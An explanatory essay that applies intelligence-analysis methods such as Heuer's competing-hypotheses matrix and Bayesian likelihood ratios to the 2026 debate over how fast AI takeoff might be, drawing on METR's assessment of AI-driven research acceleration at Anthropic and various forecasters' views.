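# Structured Analytic Techniques and the Dispute over AI Takeoff

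## What is disputed about AI takeoff, and what are structured analytic techniques?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human level at AI research to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how fast and smooth takeoff will be, and whether one company or country will end up well ahead of everyone else. Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible so that others can check it. Intelligence agencies teach them for questions where the evidence is thin and supports several readings, as is the case with takeoff.

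The core argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1964 essay, which jefftk (2026) read in full for *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Good did not say in this famous passage how much better each machine would make the next, or how long each round would take. Most of the present dispute is about those two questions.

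### Several questions under one word

People who argue about takeoff are often answering different questions. One is whether there will be a discontinuity, which in this literature means a jump in capability far larger than the earlier trend implied. If AI went through ten years of progress in twelve months, with each month's model moderately better than the last, that would be extremely fast but still continuous. It would also produce intermediate models that people could test and be alarmed by, whereas a jump would not.

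Whether AI research accelerates itself is a separate question. If AI doubles the pace of research and the pace then stays doubled, progress is faster but not accelerating. Self-acceleration requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner, even though researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. A software intelligence explosion is self-acceleration that comes from AI improving AI software, without any growth in computing power.

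How many months or years takeoff lasts depends heavily on which events mark its start and end, and two forecasters who both say "2027" can mean quite different events. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses two markers. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place roughly at the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. The other is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually every task. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes six kinds of end point, including AI taking over AI research, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and AI visibly in charge.

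Another question is whether takeoff would concentrate the advantage in one leader's hands. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Speed alone does not guarantee this. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks a very fast takeoff is quite possible, but in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) he also worries that China could steal the resulting systems partway through. Such a theft would reduce the leader's advantage without slowing the takeoff.

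Speed can also refer to either AI capability or economic and technological output, which may grow at different rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, focus mainly on output. They argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. In their summary of the paper, they add that once AI can stand in for human researchers, a century's progress in a decade is likely even without a feedback loop in AI software or further growth in computing power. A person can therefore reject the idea of self-accelerating AI research and still expect the world to change very fast. Revenue is another measure of speed. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in the first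 part of 2026. By November, Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing when measured AI progress had doubled.

### Who holds what in late 2026

The oldest position in the modern debate is that AI could jump abruptly in ability. In 2011 the trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, according to a sponsor's note to Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026). Yudkowsky held that one project's AI might improve itself from modest to overwhelming ability in a very short time, while Hanson expected growth spread over many firms. The prominent forecasts of autumn 2026 extend measured trends without such a jump, and the forecasters disagree about how steeply to extend them.

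Fast but continuous takeoff now has the most prominent advocates. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, provided nobody slows down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 and possibly in 2027; earlier in the year Patel would have said the better part of a decade. Lifland and colleagues all forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, again if there is no deliberate slowdown. (The vocabulary causes trouble here. In 2018 Christiano was the best-known defender of "slow" takeoff, by which he meant that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled over a single year. "Slow" in that sense is compatible with most of what he fears now.)

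The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues belongs near this group, though they treat an explosion as a possibility to prepare for and do not predict one. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). The paper's central calculation, as given in a Chinese news report (董, 2026, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*), is that if AI fully automates AI research and the returns to research stay near their historical estimates, progress could be ten times faster after about a year and a half, so that a year of advances at today's pace would take about five weeks.

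Others expect a slower takeoff because research depends on more than the number of researchers. For example, a million AI scientists sharing a fixed stock of chips would have to queue to run their experiments. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the probability of a software-driven explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. According to Olson's *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026), Chan and colleagues concede that limited computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs could prevent many of their scenarios.

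The remaining camp doubts that any acceleration will last. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. Naam still expects progress that is very rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a related conclusion from spending data. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of it has cost more, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that the growth assumptions behind such an explosion lack support. John Quiggin (2026),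 in *The Singularity has been postponed*, likens superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years off. He relies largely on a book review he wrote in 2005, so his article has little bearing on the measurements that have appeared since.

### What there is to go on

No AI takeoff has ever happened, so forecasters cannot measure how long past ones took. They rely instead on a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to learn from, and their forecasts depend heavily on which class they choose. Patel uses mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics where this happened, because in both, results are easy to check, and persistence and wide reading uncover a great deal that people had missed. Naam, Garicano and Imas use research in general, where keeping a steady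 pace usually takes more and more resources. Both classes fit in some respects. A critic whom Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) points out that somebody has to define a measure of success before an AI can improve on it, and that most of the job is turning fuzzy goals into measures nobody can game. Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. Settling this disagreement would require knowing how AI research goes when AI does it, which is what forecasters are trying to predict.

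Until recently, the dispute relied almost entirely on such analogies, but there is now some data from inside an AI company. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from August to October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted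 for about 80% of the current acceleration.

These measurements make it hard to maintain that there is no sign of AI speeding up AI research, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers also cannot check most of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

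The new forecasts also rest on fewer independent observations than their number suggests. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest single reason for their change of view. Patel's essay cites the same report as its first piece of evidence, and Mowshowitz lists Christiano's new predictions among the reactions to it. When three well-informed people shorten their timelines in one fortnight, they are therefore largely responding to one study. Mowshowitz complains instead that the companies had been publishing much the same thing for months and that people should have changed their views earlier.

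Forecasters who agree on the current pace of AI progress can still disagree about the future, because their predictions depend on how they extend that measurement. If progress is now twice as fast as before and stays at that pace, five years of progress at the old rate will take two and a half years. If the pace instead doubles again every six months, the same progress will take fifteen months, and the gap between the two forecasts will keep widening. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that naively extrapolating a compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about how sharply one standard series, the length of coding task that AI can complete, will bend upwards, and that this alone can produce vastly different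 predictions.

Whether progress appears to be ahead of or behind the same group's scenario can change quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. In November, they and their colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7 times, which put that acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. The findings concern different quantities and do not contradict each other, but someone who followed only one would have got the wrong impression.

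Scoring the forecasters will be difficult too. Most of the striking forecasts assume that nobody slows down, so a pause, which several of the same people are asking for, would leave those forecasts untested. If November 2027 arrives without superintelligence, that will be the outcome Christiano considered twice as likely as the alternative. If a fast takeoff does come, knowing who was right may be of little use, because "the window for action may close" once the process begins, as Chan and colleagues write in the line Olson quotes.

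### Heuer, Iraq and the Tradecraft Primer

Intelligence analysts have long worked with material of this sort, and one of them, Richards Heuer, studied the difficulty. Heuer joined the CIA in 1951 and spent 24 years in operations before moving to analysis. He was preoccupied with the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in the 1960s. Some in the agency believed Nosenko was a plant, part of a Soviet master plot to penetrate the CIA. Heuer at one time agreed, because Moscow had a motive and Nosenko's story was full of inconsistencies. He changed his mind after asking other questions, such as what the Soviets would have had to give up for a deception on that scale and whether the predictions of the plot theory had come true. The agency eventually accepted Nosenko as genuine.

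Heuer had also been reading the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments showed systematic errors in how people judge probabilities. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he argued that human minds cope badly with uncertainty and that knowing about one's biases does little to remove them. He thought analysts could do better with a procedure that forces them to write down their assumptions and alternatives. His best-known procedure is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which the analyst uses a table to compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis.

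Two intelligence failures turned this from one man's interest into official policy. The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks faulted the agencies for, among other things, a failure of imagination. In October 2002, the US intelligence community judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The Senate's inquiry concluded in 2004 that analysts had presumed from the start that Iraq had such weapons and had read ambiguous evidence to fit. That December, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a Director of National Intelligence and required the director to ensure that agencies carry out "alternative analysis" where appropriate and to have someone review their reports for sound method.

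The government's *Tradecraft Primer* of 2009 set out what this meant for analysts in practice, describing twelve techniques. Some are diagnostic, such as Heuer's matrix and the key-assumptions check, which lists the premises behind a judgement and tests each one. Others are contrarian, such as devil's advocacy, and the rest are imaginative, such as building several alternative futures. A year later Heuer and Randolph Pherson published a handbook with fifty techniques.

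Advocates say these techniques make reasoning visible and reduce bias. The first benefit comes almost automatically, because an analyst who fills in a table of hypotheses and evidence has produced something a colleague can dispute cell by cell. But visible reasoning doesn't show that bias has been reduced. That is an empirical claim about how the analyst thinks, and a neat table can record a biased judgement as easily as a sound one.

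Takeoff also differs from the subjects Heuer had in mind. In 2002 some people in Baghdad knew the truth about Iraqi weapons, and there was likewise a fact about whether Nosenko was a plant. The analyst had to infer such hidden truths from scraps of evidence, some of it possibly planted by an adversary. The takeoff dispute involves some secrets of that kind, including whatever lies under Anthropic's redactions, but the people at METR and Anthropic who have seen that material remain very unsure what to make of it. No informant can report how takeoff went, because it has not happened, and what governments and companies decide in the meantime will affect how it goes. A technique built to eliminate false accounts of the present must here help people put reasonable probabilities on several futures. In a paper that Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, the think tank RAND advises the United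 States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because so much about the course of takeoff is unknown.

### Priors, likelihood ratios and calibration

Three ideas from probability let us say exactly where two people disagree. A prior probability is how likely a person thinks a claim is before seeing a new piece of evidence. A likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Calibration is how closely the probabilities in a forecaster's record match how often the predicted events happened. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 70% likely, about 70% of them happen.

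This example uses illustrative numbers and assumes that only two hypotheses are possible. Under "loop", AI research keeps accelerating itself for years. Under "fade", AI gives research a boost that soon levels off. A reader starts with 20% on loop and 80% on fade, or odds of 1 to 4. A study then finds that one company's progress has doubled. The reader thinks such a finding had a 60% chance of turning up if loop is true and a 20% chance if fade is true, so the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, so the probability of loop is now 3/7, or about 43%.

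A second reader has the same prior and trusts the study just as much, but points out that a boost which later fades would also look like a doubling at first. This reader puts the chance of the finding under fade at 50%. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.2, and the probability of loop rises only from 20% to about 23%. The two readers accept the same finding but end up 20 points apart because they disagree about how likely it would be under fade, and they can now argue about that estimate directly. Evidence is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is far from 1. If a company would have announced record spending on either hypothesis, the announcement has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate.

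Double counting would inflate the first reader's estimate. If the reader hears that a respected forecaster has changed their mind because of the same study, and multiplies by 3 again, the odds become 9 to 4 and the probability rises to 69%, with no new information about AI.

Calibration is harder to apply to takeoff, because measuring it takes many forecasts and takeoff will happen at most once. Less than three months before the METR report, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be running at least 1.7 times faster by November 2026. By METR's estimates, progress was running at least that much faster. Events that a calibrated forecaster calls 4% likely happen about once in 25 cases, so one such miss proves little about the forecaster, though Lifland and colleagues treated it as a reason to look for mistakes in the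 model. Forecasters can build a record on smaller questions, such as benchmark scores or company revenues, but how much of that skill carries over to takeoff is a guess.

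## How does a competing-hypotheses matrix work when the question is takeoff?

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses on one piece of evidence. Takeoff could go in more than two ways, and there are many pieces of evidence, so anyone who tries to check every hypothesis against all of them soon loses track. Heuer's solution was a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side.

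Heuer designed the matrix to break a habit he describes in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book. Most analysts, he writes, pick the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the available information supports it. It usually does, because most information fits several answers, so they look no further. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can collect supporting news for months this way without noticing that most of it also fits a sceptic's view.

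### Heuer's eight steps

1. List the hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently. A hypothesis that merely lacks evidence stays on the list until there is positive evidence against it. With more than about seven, the table may become unmanageable.
2. List the evidence and arguments. These include the analyst's own assumptions, and things that ought to have happened under some hypothesis but did not.
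3. Draw the table and fill it in row by row, asking how well one piece of evidence fits each of the hypotheses before going on to the next piece.
4. Refine the table. Reword, merge or add hypotheses, and take out evidence that does not help to tell them apart, keeping a separate record of it.
5. Read down the columns and rank the hypotheses, looking for reasons to reject each one.
6. Find the few items that drive the ranking, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or had another explanation.
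7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that did badly.
8. Name in advance the future events that would suggest things are taking a different course.

Heuer thinks the third step may matter most, but he expects analysts to skip it or get it wrong because it goes against how they naturally work. He explains its purpose with the example of a doctor reading a thermometer. A fever is good evidence that the patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness it is. His worked example, with invented evidence, asks whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. A public statement by Saddam Hussein gets the same mark in every column, since he might say one thing and do the other. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are more likely if Iraq is going to retaliate, so that row is diagnostic.

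Heuer's chapter uses pluses and minuses. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes the version that agencies now teach, which has five ratings: −2 for highly inconsistent, −1 for inconsistent, 0 for neutral or not applicable, 1 for consistent and 2 for highly consistent. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings in each hypothesis's column to get its inconsistency score, and the hypothesis whose score is closest to zero ranks first. Heuer's reason for ranking hypotheses by the evidence against them is that anyone can compile a long list of facts that fit a reasonable hypothesis, whereas one solid fact against it may be enough to reject it.

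### Four hypotheses and seven rows of evidence

Four hypotheses cover most of the positions people hold on takeoff. "Jump" means that AI leaps far past human researchers, with no sign of the leap in the earlier trend. "Explosion" means that AI improves AI software faster and faster, without such a leap, and is far beyond human level within about two years. "Slow build" means that AI keeps accelerating research, but a shortage of computing power and the time experiments take spread the process over many years. "Fade" means that progress may reach a higher speed but does not keep accelerating.

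The ratings in this table are the author's illustration, and a reader should expect to disagree with some of them.

| Evidence | Jump | Explosion | Slow build | Fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trends smooth apart from a few bends, 2019–2026 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic's progress about twice as fast, year to October 2026 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems, 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
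| US productivity up 2.1% on the year, third quarter of 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leading laboratories close together, 2024–2026 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No faster growth in training compute during the speed-up, 2026 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| AI not yet making major contributions to model training on its own, October 2026 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Inconsistency score** | **−2** | **−1** | **−1** | **−2** |

**Smooth trends.** *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) measures AI systems by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but the trend was roughly linear both before and after the change. Epoch AI, which maintains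 the index, links the change to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The jump hypothesis gets −1 because the index sped up without a sudden leap. It does not get −2, because a smooth past cannot rule out a leap next year.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR added that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Explosion gets its only 2 for this evidence. Fade gets a −1 rather than a lower score, because a boost that later levels off would also begin with a doubling.

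Patel describes GPT-6 as able to solve Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar award, but unable to do a video editor's job. Such uneven ability is compatible with all four hypotheses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. None of the four hypotheses requires AI to have transformed the economy by now, though the figure is disappointing for anyone who expected that. An explosion would start inside a few companies and reach national statistics later.

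**Close competitors.** *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still in use after METR's report came out, points out that OpenAI led the index for a while after 2024 before Anthropic caught up and took the lead. People who expect a jump usually expect one project to pull far ahead, and so far none has. This is weak evidence, because competitors could stay close until one of them jumps.

**Computing power.** In the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the impressive results of Anthropic's model Mythos might have come from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute, the computing power used to train models. METR's finding that such growth did not cause the acceleration counts against that version of the fade hypothesis. It also counts against some versions of slow build. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR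 report* that if computing power were already a tight bottleneck, a surge in research labour alone should have made little difference, but it made a large one.

METR found that AI could not yet make major advances in the central parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If human-level research were to give way to something far better within two years, one might expect more than signs of life, so the explosion hypothesis gets −1 on this evidence.

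### How firm is the ranking?

The explosion and slow-build hypotheses tie for first place, so the matrix leaves the dispute roughly where it was. The fourth step allows the analyst to remove the rows on mathematics and productivity, which does not change the scores because neither row contains a negative rating. Six of the 28 ratings in the table determine the result.

The sixth step is to ask what happens if some of those six are wrong. Davidson thinks the most plausible bottleneck views were always those in which computing power starts to limit progress later, and METR's finding is not evidence against these. An analyst who defines slow build that way would change its −1 to 0, and slow build would then rank first alone. An analyst impressed by the "signs of life" could do the same for explosion.

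Jump would also tie with the leading hypotheses if its smooth-trends rating rose from −1 to 0, and there is a case for raising it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI system redraw METR's graph and found that it fits quite well with a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support a single step with no change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. That objection does not apply to a step combined with a change of pace.

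A single changed judgment would help fade more than any other hypothesis. nostalgebraist observes that the industry as a whole has not sped up twice. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody attributed the OpenAI speed-up to AI coding assistants, which were not good enough at the time. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later. If so, neither the doubling nor the absence of faster growth in training compute is still surprising under fade, since a change of training method could explain the speed-up without faster compute growth. Both of fade's negative ratings then become 0, and it alone ranks first.

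METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, says the reasons for this judgement were redacted. So the ranking in the table depends heavily on how much of the acceleration is due to AI, which outsiders cannot check.

### When the scoring rule picks the wrong hypothesis

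The result is fragile partly because of the evidence and partly because of the scoring rule. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five pieces of evidence, rated {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} for hypothesis A and {0, 0, 1, 0, −1} for hypothesis B. The inconsistency score counts only the negative ratings, so A scores −2 and B scores −1. B therefore ranks first, although four of the five items fit A very well and only one supports B, and weakly.

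Probabilities give a different answer. Suppose that the five items had probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 if A is true, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 if B is true. These numbers are illustrative, but they match the ratings in spirit. If the items are independent of each other under each hypothesis, the probability of seeing all five is their product:

- under A, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.041
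- under B, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0225

With equal priors, Bayes' rule divides each product by the sum of the two. This gives A a probability of about 65% and B about 35%, the reverse of the matrix's ranking.

Ranking hypotheses by negative evidence works well when some of that evidence nearly rules out a hypothesis. If the last item had a probability of only 0.01 under A, for example, A would drop to about 15% and B would deserve first place. The two hypotheses are equally probable when the item's probability under A is about 0.055. A rating of −2, "highly inconsistent", can stand for a probability above or below 0.055, and the analyst does not have to decide which.

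Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misapplication of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that observations can refute a universal claim such as "all swans are white" but can never prove it. Most intelligence questions concern particular events, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and few single observations could refute an answer outright. Heuer grants that the scientific method cannot apply in full to intuitive judgement, and keeps only the principle of trying to disprove hypotheses. The takeoff table contains no −2. Every negative rating is mild, and somebody has already found a way to explain each one, so takeoff is close to the worst case for a procedure that works by elimination.

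### What the critics object to

Mandel and colleagues have a more basic complaint, which is that nobody has defined "consistency". It might mean how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two resemble each other. The doubling at Anthropic resembles an explosion, but what matters is how probable a doubling was under explosion compared with the other hypotheses. Heuer does suggest asking how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, but only as an optional refinement.

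The table also has no place for priors. Two analysts who enter the same ratings will get the same scores, even if one thinks that feedback loops in technology nearly always fade and the other thinks this one is different. Heuer does tell analysts to list their assumptions as evidence, so a general belief about feedback loops could have its own row, but that row could contribute at most −2, no more than a single benchmark result.

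Double counting is harder to avoid than it looks. The philosopher Nicholaos Jones, a critic whom Mandel and colleagues cite, argued in 2018 that the method has no rule for what counts as one item of evidence, so two analysts who agree on all the facts can rank the hypotheses differently. The takeoff table has this problem because three of its seven rows come from METR's report, and those rows contain both of the negative ratings for fade.

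Suppose an analyst merges the doubling and the computing-power finding into one row, "progress doubled without faster growth in training compute". Fade would then get one −1 instead of two. Slow build might well get a 0, and Cotra's arithmetic helps explain why. Overall progress depends on both training compute and better algorithms, so for algorithms alone to double it, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the estimates are so uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about twelvefold.

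A doubling of progress from ten times the labour is about what one would expect if limited computing power were already slowing research. With the merged row, slow build scores 0, explosion −1, fade −1 and jump −2, so slow build now wins outright even though the facts are the same.

Tim van Gelder, a philosopher who works on argument mapping, raised other objections in 2007 and 2008. The method requires many separate judgements, most of which contribute little, as the 22 idle ratings in the takeoff table illustrate. It also treats the hypotheses as a flat list, although some are versions of others. Fade, for example, covers both a speed-up that dies away and a permanent move to a higher but steady speed. In 2006, a group at Mercyhurst College proposed that analysts split a hypothesis into more specific ones as the evidence allows, but someone still has to think of those versions. None of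 the four columns allows for a government-ordered pause, which could produce a slow takeoff for reasons unrelated to computing power, and no scoring rule can correct for a missing column. Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn argue in *Constructing Cassandra* (2013) that an agency's culture and identity can exclude hypotheses before analysis starts.

Van Gelder's deepest objection is that evidence is consistent or inconsistent with a hypothesis only given further assumptions. For example, the row on mathematical proofs got a 1 in every column, yet Patel uses the proofs to argue for rapid self-improvement. That argument assumes that results in AI research are also easy to check, and that advances in AI tend to be general, as when researchers designed the transformer architecture for translation and it turned out to work for predicting text and generating images. The proofs are strong evidence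 for rapid self-improvement if both premises hold, and otherwise are evidence only about mathematics. The table records only the rating, so a reader who sees a 1 cannot tell which premises the analyst rejected. An analyst could add each premise as its own row, in line with Heuer's second step, but the table would not connect it to the evidence it supports. Van Gelder's alternative, hypothesis mapping, shows those connections.

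### Heuer's reply, and two repairs

Heuer warned analysts against taking the totals too seriously: "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." The count of minuses ranks the hypotheses only roughly, because some evidence matters more than other evidence. If analysts disagree with the result, Heuer argued, they must have left out something that influences them and should go back and add it. On this view, the matrix is a record of an analyst's thinking and a way to find the few items that most influence it.

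This is a fair defence of the table, but accepting it means giving up most of the case for the scores. If analysts are free to add rows until the ranking looks right, they can reach whatever conclusion seemed right to them at the start. Their colleagues can still see which rows determined the ranking. Experiments are needed to show whether analysts who use the method also judge more accurately.

One repair is to answer Heuer's optional question with a probability in every cell. Marco Valtorta and colleagues proposed a Bayesian extension of this kind in 2005. The next table gives these probabilities for the five remaining rows, again using the author's illustrative numbers. The entry for computing power is the probability of that finding given that progress had already doubled, which removes the double counting between the two rows.

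| Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Jump | Explosion | Slow build | Fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth trends | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Progress doubled at Anthropic | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Laboratories close together | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| No faster growth in training compute, given the doubling | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| AI not yet contributing on its own | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
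| **Result with equal priors** | **8%** | **35%** | **36%** | **20%** |

Explosion and slow build are tied again, but the table now shows how far they lead the other hypotheses. It also lets people use their own priors. A sceptic who starts with 15% on explosion, 40% each on slow build and fade, and 5% on jump ends with 19% on explosion. An enthusiast who starts with 50% on explosion, 25% on slow build, 15% on fade and 10% on jump ends with 58% on explosion. The gap between them widens from 35 points to 39 after they consider the evidence, even though they agree on every number in the table. If these likelihoods are anywhere near right, most of the disagreement about explosion comes from people's priors.

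The table also makes weak points easier to find. If nostalgebraist is right that we should have expected a doubling anyway, its probability under fade might be 0.5 rather than the table's 0.2. Changing that one number raises the probability of fade from 20% to 39%, making it the most probable hypothesis.

Even with probabilities, the result depends on how the flat list divides the hypotheses. Splitting fade into its two versions and giving all five hypotheses equal priors raises fade's combined share from 20% to 34% with no new evidence. The numbers also look more exact than they are, since nobody knows that the chance of smooth trends under jump is 0.4 rather than 0.25.

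Simon Pope and Audun Jøsang tried to deal with this false precision in a version of the matrix that they published in 2005. It uses subjective logic, in which an opinion about a claim has separate numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. A base rate determines how much of the uncertainty counts towards the claim, so the probability is belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. For the claim that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, an outsider who has seen only the public evidence might have 0.3 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.6 uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 60%. An insider who has read everything and remains torn might have 0.6 belief, 0.4 disbelief and no uncertainty, which also gives 60%. If Anthropic lifts its redactions, the outsider should change their mind much more readily than the insider. A single probability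 would hide that difference, which matters when a company has withheld most of the best evidence. However, analysts have to make up even more numbers to use this version of the matrix.

### Which observations would separate the hypotheses

Of the seven rows, the doubling at Anthropic best separates explosion from fade, and the limited autonomy of current AI best separates explosion from slow build. The proofs and the productivity figure separate the hypotheses very little by themselves, though both feature prominently in public argument. The more useful result of the exercise is a list of things that nobody has yet observed, at least publicly.

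Robinson (2021), in *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis*, suggests a way to order such a list. Robinson, who works at a British defence laboratory, counts a possible observation as valuable if it would change the conclusion. Analysts more often look for whatever would make them most certain, which in Robinson's view encourages confirmation bias because it favours evidence that strengthens the leading hypothesis.

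By that standard, one of the best things to watch is OpenAI's rate of progress over the coming year. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration, and OpenAI's own AI systems are about as useful to its researchers, then OpenAI should soon speed up for a second time. It should not if Anthropic was only catching up on reasoning training. Suppose the probability of a second speed-up is 0.7 under explosion, 0.5 under slow build, 0.3 under jump and 0.1 under fade. Starting from the results in the table, a second speed-up would raise the probability of explosion from 35% to 52% and lower that of fade from 20% to 4%. Without one, explosion would fall to 20% and fade would rise to 35%. Another quarter of ordinary productivity growth would barely change the probability of any of the four hypotheses.

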